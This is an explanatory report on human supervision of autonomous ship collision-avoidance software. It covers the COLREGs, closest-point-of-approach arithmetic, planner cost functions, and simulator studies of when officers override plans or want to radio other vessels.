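# Human intervention in autonomous ship collision avoidance and the role of communication with other ships

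## How a supervised autonomous ship avoids a collision

An autonomous ship is a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes safety rules for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The term covers both ships with a full crew and software that only advises them, and ships with nobody on board whose instruments are watched by a person ashore. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* that the degree of autonomy can also change during a voyage. For example, software may run the ship almost alone on the open sea, and people may take back much of the work as it approaches a port.

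Ships without crews are still rare, but the number of successful trials is growing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). In May 2026 IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary, but IMO expects a binding version to take effect on 1 January 2032. Under the Code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from an office ashore.

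A supervised autonomous ship can leave collision avoidance to software, which detects a risk of collision and plans, or carries out, a change of course or speed. A supervisor, on board or in a remote operation centre ashore, watches the system and may take over from it. "Intervention", or "override", means the supervisor rejecting, changing or replacing the planned manoeuvre. This raises the questions of when the supervisor should step in and whether to talk to the other ship. Experienced officers often want to settle an awkward encounter by radio, but official guidance based on past collisions warns against it.

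One encounter shows where these questions arise. Own ship, as seafarers call the vessel they are responsible for, is heading north at 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour) in clear weather and open water. Another ship, the target vessel, is 4 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of own ship, heading west at 12 knots. Both have engines, and neither has changed course yet.

### Detecting the target vessel

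*COLREG* (2026) requires every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". On a conventional ship, the officer on the bridge does this with the help of radar. An autonomous ship needs more sensors, with more overlap between them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists day and night cameras, laser scanners, sound detectors and weather instruments. Software merges their readings into one picture of what is nearby and how it is moving.

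Much of that picture comes from the other ships. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed to other ships and to the shore. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets out which ships must carry it: ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. From 2028 a ship may instead carry the VHF data exchange system, a faster and more secure successor. Yachts, kayaks and many fishing boats fall below these limits, so the software cannot assume that the sea is empty when it receives no AIS signal. The routine broadcast also has no field for the turn an officer intends to make next.

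### Judging the risk

Seafarers have long judged the risk of collision by watching another ship's compass bearing. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships will probably collide. In the example, the target vessel bears north-east at the start and still bears north-east ten minutes later, at half the distance.

Software puts two numbers on the same idea. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance that will separate the ships if both keep their present course and speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is the time left until then. Let **r** be the position of the target vessel relative to own ship, and **w** its velocity relative to own ship, which is the target's velocity minus own ship's. Then

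TCPA = −(**r** · **w**) / |**w**|²

CPA = |**r** + **w** × TCPA|

The dot stands for multiplying the two east components, multiplying the two north components, and adding the results. The vertical bars stand for length.

With vectors written as (east, north), the target vessel's relative position is (4, 4). Its velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so the relative velocity **w** is (−12, −12). The dot product of the relative position and **w** is −96, and the squared length of **w** is 288. TCPA is therefore 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. In that time the relative position goes from (4, 4) to (0, 0), so the CPA is zero and the ships collide.

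Now suppose own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard (right). Its velocity becomes (6, 10.4) and the relative velocity becomes (−18, −10.4). TCPA falls to about 16 minutes and the CPA grows to about 1.5 miles.

Whether 1.5 miles is enough is a matter of judgement. *Safety of autonomous shipping* (Porathe, 2019) cites a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, which recommends aiming for 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. To reach 2 miles, own ship would need to turn about 42 degrees instead of 30.

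Software needs a threshold for time as well as distance. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed around *Telemetron*, a boat that can reach 18 metres a second, or 35 knots. The system labels another vessel a risk when the CPA is below 900 metres and the TCPA is below 270 seconds. It removes the label only at wider limits, so that the label does not flicker on and off. The paper's printed formula for TCPA lacks a minus sign, and would put the collision in the example 20 minutes in the past.

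With those settings, software on own ship would class the target vessel as safe until four and a half minutes before impact, when the two ships were about 1.3 miles apart. That may suit an agile boat, but a cargo ship officer who wants to pass at 2 miles would have become uneasy long before then, and might well have taken over even though the system was working as designed.

### Which ship must keep clear

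The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREGs) apply to both crewed and autonomous ships. Rules 13 to 15 cover three kinds of encounter between ships in sight of each other.

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the line straight out from its side, is overtaking. It must keep clear, and may pass on either side.
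- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two ships under power meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side (left to left). An officer in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on, in the text of the rule that Portreath Harbour publishes.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** Two ships under power cross at some other angle. The ship that has the other on its own starboard side must keep clear and, where circumstances allow, must not pass ahead of it.

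In a crossing or an overtaking, the ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action. Rule 17 is harder to follow because the stand-on vessel's duty changes as the ships get closer. At first it must hold its course and speed so that the other ship can plan around it. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre, but in a crossing it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side. When the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

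Under Rule 8, a ship should manoeuvre in good time and by enough for the other ship to notice, avoiding a series of small adjustments. If there is enough room, changing course is better than changing speed.

In the example, the target vessel is 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way. The natural manoeuvre is a clear turn to starboard to pass behind the target vessel, which should meanwhile keep heading west.

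The system that Eriksen and colleagues built looks up each vessel's bearing and course in a chart of sectors and assigns one of six labels: safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. The edges of the sectors are a weak point. Eriksen and colleagues note that court decisions suggest a limit of about 6 degrees for courses to count as nearly opposite, but they widened the head-on sector to 22.5 degrees to make the classification more robust. A court could therefore treat a ship 15 degrees off the opposite course as crossing when the software treats it as head-on. If that ship were to port of the autonomous ship, its officer would expect to give way while the autonomous ship held its course, but would see it turn instead.

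### Words that are hard to program

These rules do not define "early" in miles or minutes, or "substantial" in degrees. Porathe identifies both words as problems for programmers, along with "the ordinary practice of seamen" in Rule 2, which requires customary caution without defining it. The table applies the formulas to several manoeuvres in the example, assuming that own ship turns instantly and the target vessel holds its course and speed.

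| Own ship's manoeuvre | CPA (miles) | Minutes until CPA, from the start | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | Collision |
| 10° to starboard at once | 0.5 | 18 | Behind the target |
| 30° to starboard at once | 1.5 | 16 | Behind the target |
| 60° to starboard at once | 2.8 | 13 | Behind the target |
| 30° to starboard after 10 minutes | 0.7 | 18 | Behind the target |
| 30° to port at once | 1.5 | 27 | Ahead of the target |

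Waiting ten minutes halves the distance that the same turn achieves. A programmer cannot determine from the arithmetic which row of the table is early and substantial enough. A turn of 60 degrees has few drawbacks on an empty ocean, but in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore it may bring own ship close to a third ship, and the manoeuvre to avoid that ship may create a fourth encounter. Porathe expects such a cascade to be unpredictable.

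Custom adds to the difficulty because it sometimes conflicts with the rules. An officer of the *Stena Carisma*, a ferry that ran between Sweden and Denmark at more than 30 knots, told Porathe, "We always keep out of the way of everything that moves". The ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør had a similar habit. An officer who knew the route would expect such a ferry to give way even when it had the right to stand on, but a planner based only on the COLREGs would not account for this.

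In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe rejects rewriting the rules with numbers in them, because a text with a figure for every case would be very long and still incomplete, and because ships and seafarers change over time. Porathe would put the precision in the software instead. Designers could study AIS records of an area to see how far apart ships usually keep, then derive local values for "early" and "substantial". The proposal is sensible, but AIS records don't show why ships acted as they did, and Porathe concedes that the right values would also vary with traffic density.

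### Choosing a manoeuvre

Once the software has classified the encounter, it needs a path. Many planners compare candidate paths by giving each a total cost and picking the lowest. In outline:

total cost = *a* × risk of collision + *b* × breach of the rules + *c* × deviation from the route

The designers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. In the table, the turns of 30 degrees to port and to starboard produce the same CPA, so the planner cannot choose between them on distance alone. But the turn to port takes own ship across the target vessel's bow, contrary to Rule 15. The rule term penalizes that path, so the planner turns to starboard. The route term keeps it from turning 60 or 90 degrees when a smaller turn is enough.

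In practice the penalties are more elaborate, and planning often happens in layers. The system from Eriksen and colleagues has three. The top layer plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The middle layer plans six minutes ahead and replans every minute. It penalises leaving the route and being on the wrong side of another vessel, such as in front of one it must give way to. It also penalises changes of course and speed in a way that favours one obvious turn, as Rule 8 requires. The path may not enter an ellipse drawn around any vessel the ship has to avoid, so the risk of collision with these vessels is a fixed limit rather than a penalty. The bottom layer replans every five seconds by comparing the total penalties of a finite set of short paths, and it handles emergencies and ships that ignore the rules.

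The three layers avoided collision in all three scenarios that Eriksen and colleagues simulated, including some with vessels that broke the rules. However, the simulator supplied the exact position, course and speed of every vessel, which no sensor at sea can do.

If the designer gives deviation from the route a large weight, the ship stays closer to its route and passes other ships more closely. A supervisor who would have left 2 miles may think the plan is wrong even when it complies with every rule, and the plotted line does not show which weight led to it.

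### Alert, approval and takeover

The supervisor now needs to know about the encounter. The MASS Code recommends a single alert, where practicable, for a situation that needs attention, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. An alarm about a dangerous target should sound at the station that handles collision avoidance.

Zhang and colleagues describe collision avoidance as a loop. The system raises an alarm and tries to generate a solution, the supervisor accepts or overrides it, and a person or the system carries out the chosen action. The loop repeats until the danger has passed. An encounter can take five courses. In the simplest, the system detects the problem and proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor agrees, and the system carries it out. The supervisor may instead reject the proposal and steer the ship. The system may also detect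 the problem but find no solution, or miss the problem while the supervisor notices it. In the worst case, neither detects it.

If the supervisor doesn't respond, what the ship does depends on how its designers divided the work. Some systems wait for **approval** before they carry out a plan. If the supervisor in the example is busy or slow, own ship stays on its old course and collides. Other systems carry out the plan by default and give the supervisor a **veto**, so without a response own ship makes the turn, whether it is good or bad. Requiring approval therefore protects the ship better from a faulty plan, but it makes even a good plan depend on a prompt human response.

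An operator **steering by hand from a remote operation centre** sends course, speed or rudder orders over a data link and sees the surroundings through cameras and radar. The intervention is the decision to take control, after which there is no longer a plan to approve or veto. Zhang and colleagues call this remote control and distinguish it from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors the ship and steps in only when needed.

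A remote operator either follows the encounter and decides whether to take over, or stands by until the system requests help. If the system misjudges an encounter and does not detect its error, an operator on standby has little chance of catching it. Staffing constraints still favour standby. Under one concept in the review by Zhang and colleagues, a single operator would supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, giving each about ten minutes an hour, while the whole encounter in the example lasts 20 minutes.

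A supervisor can err by taking over needlessly, failing to take over, or taking over at the wrong moment. Own ship's turn to starboard at the start of the encounter needs no correction, and a supervisor who cancelled it to gain time to think would make the situation worse.

### What the other officer means to do

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that the target vessel will keep its current course and speed. This is part of the definition of CPA and TCPA. Most planners also use this assumption, or a refined version of it, to predict the target's path without contacting anyone on board. Porathe observes that a calculated collision course may not be a real one, because the other ship's intentions may be unknown. The target's next planned turn may remove an apparent danger.

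The two ships' turns can also cancel each other out. Suppose own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard just as the officer on the target vessel loses patience and turns 30 degrees to port. The CPA is zero again, and the ships will collide in less than 15 minutes, although either turn alone would have been enough. Rule 17 discourages the turn to port for this reason, but a planner cannot rely on every officer to obey it. The planner can only measure the target vessel's new course, recalculate and turn again with less room.

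A person could ask the target vessel over very high frequency (VHF) voice radio, which ships carry to speak to each other and to the shore. Its range is well beyond the distances in the example, and AIS supplies the name to call. A supervisor ashore can use the radio too, since under the MASS Code a remote control station should be able to communicate through the ship. The call might end in a passing agreement, an understanding that own ship will go behind and the target vessel will hold its course. Ships can also reach such an understanding through the sound signals in Rule 34 or by exchanging data.

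If the impatient officer had heard those words in time, he or she might not have turned to port. But the ships in the example close at 17 knots, so if the supervisor delays the autonomous ship's turn for a three-minute conversation, the CPA falls from about 1.5 miles to 1.2, even if both sides understand each other perfectly.

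## Simulator tests of when supervisors intervene

In a simulator, researchers can put different supervisors in the same encounter, show them the same plan and compare their decisions. At sea, each encounter happens only once, so if a supervisor overrides the system and the ships pass safely, nobody can know whether the system's own plan would have worked just as well. Simulator comparisons suit supervised ships better than ships steered by hand. Officers who steer from the start soon create different traffic situations, while a ship under automatic control follows the same track in every run until somebody takes over.

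One experiment in Norway used this method to test whether supervisors intervene when, and only when, they should. Its traffic came from Storfjorden, a fjord in the north-west of the country where ferries cross the path of other ships.

### The Storfjord experiment

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes a test with seven deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea. The students were told to imagine themselves in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. In this scenario, they knew where the ships were but could not follow each one's situation in detail. A ship's software raised a flag to have a person check its intentions, and the student then went to that ship's bridge.

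The full bridge simulator had a 120-degree view, radar, steering and engine controls, and two electronic charts. Own ship was an 80-metre container ship that manoeuvred well. One chart showed its original route, with the system's planned manoeuvre as a dotted red line. The students got no other explanation of the plan. The autopilot would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the alert unless the student vetoed it and took over. In some scenarios the plan was to hold course and speed because own ship was the stand-on vessel.

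An experienced navigator had drawn the plans in advance, which the students did not know. No collision avoidance software was running. Each student went through eight scenarios in random order, which gave 56 runs. The researchers chose difficult scenarios from a record of 1,010 real ferry crossings. In several of the original encounters, ships had departed from the COLREGs.

In Scenario 1, one of the simpler cases, a northbound ferry approaches from own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way. Another ship approaches from port and must give way to own ship, and a third, heading west, poses no risk. The plan follows the rules by taking own ship behind the ferry, so the student should not intervene.

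Three experts independently assessed whether each scenario called for an intervention, and found that four did and four did not. The method excludes any scenario on which the experts disagree. That makes the scoring unambiguous, but it also removes encounters about which competent officers differ, which a supervisor at sea would still have to handle. Such disagreement does occur. In Japan, panels of captains, pilots and other nautical experts pass or fail the planning software of autonomous ships. Kokubun (2026), in *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)*, reports that a developer wanted to avoid experts giving differing opinions on the same results.

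The four plans that called for intervention were only mildly faulty. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of them would have led to a collision, but better solutions existed. A student who failed to intervene therefore accepted a poorer manoeuvre.

### Scoring a supervisor

Every run ends in one of four ways.

| | Scenario calls for intervention | Scenario calls for none |
|---|---|---|
| Student intervenes | Needed intervention, if in time | Needless intervention |
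| Student does not intervene | Missed intervention | Correctly left alone |

An intervention that comes too late counts as missed. Three measures follow from these counts:

sensitivity = needed interventions made in time / all runs that called for one

specificity = runs correctly left alone / all runs that called for none

accuracy = all correct decisions / all runs

One student, whom the researchers labelled candidate 1, intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four that called for it, so sensitivity was 4/4 (1). The student refrained from intervening in only one of the four scenarios that called for no intervention, so specificity was 1/4 (0.25). Overall accuracy was 5/8 (0.625).

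A person who took over every time without looking at the screen would match candidate 1's sensitivity of 1. That person's accuracy would be 0.5, and candidate 1 made only one more correct decision. Candidate 4 intervened only twice, so they missed at least two of the four poor plans and had a sensitivity of no more than 0.5. If both interventions were right, candidate 4's accuracy would still be 0.75, higher than candidate 1's. Accuracy gives a missed intervention the same weight as a needless one, so a shipowner who is far more worried about missed interventions should look at the other two measures separately. Candidate 7 had the highest accuracy of the group and scored well on both of those measures.

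Across all 56 runs, the students missed as many interventions as they made needlessly, so the group's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were identical. The students made five needless interventions in scenario 5, described below, and candidate 1 made at least two more in other scenarios. The group must therefore also have missed at least seven, which means at least 14 of its 56 decisions were wrong and none of its three scores can have been above 0.75.

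### Easy and difficult encounters

Results varied as much between scenarios as between students. In scenario 8, all seven students intervened and were right to do so. In scenario 5, five of the seven intervened although the experts saw no need, so accuracy for that scenario was 0.29.

Two of these five interventions led to a close-quarters situation, with ships so near each other that collision became a real danger. The students involved had not noticed, and in interviews afterwards they believed they had understood the traffic and acted adequately. These two runs are the experiment's most worrying result on whether overriding makes an encounter safer, because the students replaced a sound plan with a worse one without realising it.

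In Scenario 5, one of the target vessels behaved unexpectedly. A ferry that was the stand-on vessel gave way to a larger cruise ship, contrary to Rule 15. A student who expected the ferry to hold its course would have had a minute or two to work out why it didn't, whereas the experts could replay the scenario as often as they liked. An officer at sea might have called the ferry, but the equipment that Madsen and colleagues list for the simulator bridge does not include a radio. The experiment therefore gives no indication of how often the students would have wanted to speak to the other ship.

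With one target vessel, students could usually work out the system's reasoning from the plotted line alone. A turn to starboard for a ship on the starboard side meant that the system had detected the ship, determined that its own vessel had to give way and was about to do so. Five of the seven students said in interviews that the reasoning was much harder to work out when the system had to account for more than one ship.

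Almost all of them pointed to the same scenario, in which two ships approached from starboard. The students thought the plan would turn own ship to port and take it ahead of both. In fact, the plan took own ship behind the first ship, then turned it to port to leave more room for the second. The experts still considered the plan poor, and the score records only whether someone took over, so a student who rejected the plan because of this misreading would have been credited with a correct intervention.

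### Trust and the feeling of understanding

After the eight scenarios, the students rated the system by marking a point on a line, and Madsen and colleagues converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100%.

| What the students rated | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| Reliability | 19% | 98% | 61% |
| Trustworthiness | 32% | 71% | 58% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 16% | 75% | 44% |
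| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions | 21% | 78% | 59% |
| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the traffic | 11% | 69% | 40% |
| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 65% | 100% | 87% |
| Overall experience | 59% | 88% | 74% |

The students liked the system more than they trusted it. All seven said in the interviews that a system like it would be helpful, even when they disagreed with its suggestions. Half of the system's suggestions were poor, yet two students said that none had been misleading.

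The researchers found no connection between how well students said they understood the system and how well they supervised it. Students who reported a good understanding were not more accurate, and those who reported a poor one did not intervene more often. If the questionnaire numbers the students in the same order as the test results, candidate 7, the most accurate supervisor, was the least comfortable relying on the system for critical decisions (16%), while candidate 1, who overrode it in seven of eight scenarios, was among the most comfortable (68%).

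Seven people are too few to rule out a connection between understanding and accuracy. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The finding is still a reason not to accept a supervisor's confidence as proof of competence, particularly given the two students who felt sure of themselves in scenario 5.

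### Acting sooner

Several students who intervened needlessly gave the same reason, which was that they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The questionnaire contains the same complaint. Asked whether any suggestions had been misleading, two students answered that the system should start its manoeuvre sooner. (The published answers to this question add up to eight for seven students, so one student probably appears twice.)

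This reason puts part of the scoring in doubt. The system waited one to two minutes before acting, and the bridge had no way to tell it to start immediately. Officers have good reason to dislike that wait, because a give-way vessel has a duty to act early. A student who agreed with the plan but wanted to start sooner had to take over the ship. The scoring counts that as a needless intervention, although the student may have steered almost the same course as the system would have.

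The measured specificity therefore depends partly on the interface. The researchers suggested that a system should carry out a manoeuvre promptly once the user has approved it. An approval button would have turned an unknown number of needless interventions into approvals without changing the students' judgement.

Students also intervened for reasons other than impatience. The fastest intervention came 15 seconds after the alert, hardly long enough to study a plan among several ships, and the researchers suspected that some students distrusted the system. Students also tended to take manual control when they could not explain a plan to themselves. All seven asked for a function that would simulate the situation through to its end. However, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, later observed a tendency toward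 passive decision-making when they added this kind of information to the display.

### When faulty plans are rare

Half of the plans in the Storfjord experiment were poor. The researchers needed a high proportion because, if only one plan in a hundred had been poor, they would have had to run hundreds of scenarios to see a handful of cases that needed intervention. But no shipowner would install a system that planned badly half the time. With fewer poor plans, a larger share of interventions would be unnecessary at the same sensitivity and specificity.

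Suppose a supervisor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.7 and receives 1,000 alerts. If 1 plan in 100 is faulty, 10 alerts come with a faulty plan and 990 with a sound one. The supervisor catches 0.7 × 10 = 7 of the faulty plans and misses 3, but also overrides 0.3 × 990 = 297 of the sound plans. The table compares this with less reliable systems.

| Faulty plans | Needed interventions | Missed interventions | Needless interventions | Share of interventions that are needed |
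|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 70 | 30 | 270 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 3 | 297 | 2% |

A person with the same skill is right in 70% of interventions in the first row and in about 2% in the last. In the last row, specificity would have to rise from 0.7 to about 0.993 for needless interventions not to outnumber needed ones.

Many of the 297 needless interventions would be harmless, such as a turn made a minute early. But the supervisor in the last row prevents only 7 faulty manoeuvres, so if more than about 1 in 42 of the needless interventions created a situation as dangerous as a faulty plan, supervision would add more danger than it removed. In scenario 5, two out of five did. That ratio comes from a handful of runs in an unusually confusing encounter and is not a reliable guide to ordinary voyages, but even a much lower rate could exceed 1 in 42.

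It is less clear how often real planners go wrong. The Japanese assessments that Kokubun describes tested each planner in 13 encounters with one other ship, 67 with two, and further scenarios drawn from practice, real traffic and accidents. A planner fails if it breaks the rules or manoeuvres in an unacceptably dangerous way, for instance by trying to pass between two approaching ships, or by avoiding one ship and then turning back to its course into the path of the other. The planners passed all eight assessments for the programme's four demonstration ships. Planners that made poor plans half the time would have been very unlikely to pass them all. But the assessments used a fast simulator that assumes complete and accurate sensor data, so the results do not show how often planners would make faulty plans at sea.

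The calculation also holds the supervisor's behaviour constant, which is unrealistic because people adjust to the system they are using. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested the Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring system, a product from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students. The system suggested changes of course or speed, which the navigators were free to ignore. When a suggestion clashed with a navigator's own plan early in a scenario, the navigator tended to criticise the system strongly and stop regarding it as useful. Navigators seemed more tolerant of later clashes if the early suggestions had matched their plans.

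Aylward and colleagues drew these observations from group interviews and did not count right and wrong decisions, but the observations still suggest how the Storfjord results might change with a better system. The students met a poor plan in every second scenario, so they had reason to be suspicious, which would push them towards needless interventions. A supervisor who had watched a hundred good plans in a row would probably override fewer good plans, which would raise specificity. But sensitivity might fall too, because the supervisor might also let a faulty plan through.

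### Watchkeepers who trusted the autopilot

Another simulator experiment put 28 people in charge of a large bulk carrier on autopilot. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets in the last phase of their training. Each stood watch alone in daylight and light traffic, with a lot of routine paperwork to complete.

After the ship had passed an oncoming vessel, the gyrocompass, which the autopilot uses to hold its heading, began to drift. The ship turned slowly off course while the display still showed it on the correct heading. The participants could have noticed the magnetic compass clicking, the clouds moving across the view, or the other ships no longer being where they should have been. After 414 seconds, with the ship 20 degrees off course, an alarm sounded. The exercise ended 660 seconds after the fault began.

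Twelve of the 28 participants reacted, seven of them before the alarm. The other 16 never did, even with the alarm sounding. The group's sensitivity, by the measure used for the students in Norway, was 12/28, or 0.43. It was 0.25 if only reactions before the alarm are counted. The fastest participant took more than three and a half minutes to react.

Participants' stated attitudes again predicted their behaviour poorly. Some who missed the fault had said that they did not trust autonomous systems and that alarms helped them stay aware of their situation. Extra training in automated systems made no visible difference. Five of the 14 participants with this training noticed the fault, compared with seven of the 14 without it.

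The researchers interpreted the result as complacency, in which people stop checking a system because they assume that it works. A simpler explanation for part of it is that some participants may have been too busy with their paperwork to look up. Of those who completed more than half of their paperwork, all but one missed the fault, and that one reacted only after the alarm. Distraction is hard to separate from misplaced trust, however, since a person who did not trust the autopilot would presumably have left the paperwork for later. The order of the exercises also mattered. Nine of the 12 detections came from participants who had just been through another exercise with repeated fire alarms, perhaps because the alarms had put them on their guard.

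The watchkeepers had to discover the problem themselves, whereas in the Storfjord experiment a flag showed the students that something required their attention. Together, the two experiments suggest that supervisors may do too much when a system alerts them and too little when it does not, and a remote operator on standby faces both risks.

### Using the software as the yardstick

Experts are expensive and sometimes disagree, which is a reason to let software do the scoring. *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) proposes this for training remote operators, whom instructors normally judge by their own guidelines. An automatic collision avoidance system intervenes in the simulator exercise, and the model compares the trainee's decisions in each time interval with what the system does in an equivalent situation. The trainees' decisions diverged from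 the system's.

Comparison by interval measures how well a person steers after taking over, which is where the two students in scenario 5 went wrong. The Norwegian scoring records only whether someone took over. A computed benchmark also gives the same result every time.

But an officer can diverge from the software without making an error. Turns of 30 and 60 degrees may both be safe, and an officer may choose the larger one to make the ship's intentions obvious to the target vessel. Such a score is even less suited to supervisors, because their job is to notice when the system is wrong, and they would lose marks for doing so on a test that treats the system's behaviour as the standard. Someone outside the system has to decide which plans are bad, as the three experts did in Norway.

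### Students and experienced officers

Most of the evidence about interventions in these tests comes from students and junior officers. The Norwegian students knew simulators well but were new to supervising an automatic system, and the researchers acknowledged that more practice might have changed the results.

Experience at sea might also change these results, but the direction is unclear. In a comparison of how experts and novices steer to avoid a collision, the experts used the rudder earlier and more consistently, while the novices reacted late and varied more in their headings. Experienced officers might therefore understand a crowded situation faster and make fewer of the mistakes seen in scenario 5. They might also be less willing to wait through a two-minute countdown, and so take over more often.

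Kato (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, put such people in a simulated remote operation centre in Japan. The 16 participants, who included nine captains and a pilot, all held officers' certificates. Working in pairs, they monitored a container ship and took avoiding action when necessary. Alerts for approaching ships depended on distance as well as time, with a TCPA threshold of 12 minutes, so the design allowed far more warning than the students in Norway had.

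The participants emphasised experience on board for both the operator in the centre who monitors the ship and the one who decides when to manoeuvre. Kato concluded that seagoing experience is essential for both roles and that the second may require more than five years of it, at least when two people share the work. These conclusions rest on the participants' views of the skills required. The participants had seagoing experience themselves, and Kato did not score their interventions as right or wrong.

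## User studies in which officers wanted to talk to the other ship

In the Storfjord experiment, the bridge had no radio, and several students who took over needlessly said they had wanted to act sooner. In a later Norwegian study, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced officers a planned manoeuvre for meeting two oncoming vessels, along with the software's reasons for choosing it. Three rejected the plan because they wanted to contact the other vessels and instead take a manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule.

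The study was about explanations, and the officers brought up wanting to contact the other ship without being prompted. It is one of the few studies to directly observe experienced officers rejecting a plan for this reason.

### Explaining a plan by comparison

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. An officer may wonder why the ship is about to turn to starboard instead of slowing down. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by comparing what the system chose (the "fact") with an alternative (the "foil").

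Jose and colleagues generated such explanations for a planner that considers a set of changes to the autopilot's course and speed and picks the path with the lowest total cost. The planner follows that path for five seconds, then chooses again. The total is a plain sum of seven costs, which cover the risk of collision, compliance with the COLREGs, a related transition cost, deviation from the autopilot's course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed.

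Let *S* be the situation, τ\* the chosen path, τ′ the alternative, and *f*(*S*, τ) the amount that one of the named costs, *f*, adds for a path τ. A contrastive explanation draws on the costs for which the chosen path does better:

*F*exp = { *f* : *f*(*S*, τ\*) < *f*(*S*, τ′) }

Of these costs, the display shows only the one with the largest difference *f*(*S*, τ′) − *f*(*S*, τ\*). Since the raw value would mean little to an officer, the software converts it into more familiar terms. It gives the CPA for collision risk and the rule number for a breach of the COLREGs.

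In this example, a ship heading north must give way to another crossing from its starboard side. Its planner assigns the following costs, which are invented for illustration.

| Cost | Keep course | Turn 30° to starboard | Turn 30° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Breach of the rules | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Deviation from course | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 140 | 16 | 46 |

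The planner chooses the turn to starboard. Compared with keeping course, its largest benefit is a 90-point reduction in collision risk, so the display would show the officer that the turn increases the CPA, for example from zero to 1.5 miles. Its only advantage over a turn to port is in the second row, so the explanation would be that a turn to port breaks Rule 15.

Unless two paths tie, the method always has something to display, because the path with the lower total must score lower on at least one item. But the method leaves out everything the alternative does better. In the table, keeping course scores six points lower for deviation, and the explanation would not mention this.

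### Four officers and four encounters

The four participants held, or had held, deck officer certificates at management level (captain or chief mate). Jose and colleagues asked them to imagine supervising a collision avoidance system and showed them four recorded encounters in calm conditions on a ferry route. Own ship was a simulated version of *Telemetron*, the fast 8-metre boat for which Eriksen and colleagues designed their planner.

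Each video began some time before the planned manoeuvre. The display showed the planned path, the original route and one alternative, which the researchers chose because a seafarer might consider it. It also gave an explanation for each comparison. The officers could pause and rewind before writing down whether they accepted or declined the plan.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
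| One vessel, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One vessel, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two vessels crossing, own ship giving way to one and standing on for the other | 3 | 1 |

Twelve of the sixteen decisions were to accept. Three of the four refusals came in the third encounter, and all three officers gave wanting to communicate with the other ship as a reason. The fourth came from one of the same officers, and Jose and colleagues do not give a reason for it.

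In the third encounter, one officer accepted the plan and said that the comparison with the alternative had helped. The other three saw the same comparison and preferred the alternative, although it broke a rule. The alternative was presumably a turn to port, contrary to Rule 14. Such a turn is safe only if the oncoming vessels do not make the starboard turn that the rule requires, so an officer who wants to turn to port has good reason to ask them first.

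A better explanation would not have removed this reason for overriding. Explanations of the plan can only refer to the costs the planner adds up, and none of these represents what another officer has agreed to do. The three officers may have fully understood the plan and still wanted an agreement with the other ship, which the planner could not provide.

The officers had no radio, and nothing further happened after they declined a plan, so it is unknown whether contact would have helped. The other vessels might not have answered, agreed or kept to the agreement, and the alternative might not have been safer than the plan. The target vessels also followed a script that kept them on a straight course whatever own ship did. If real vessels had made the turn required by Rule 14 early enough, an officer might have seen no need to call.

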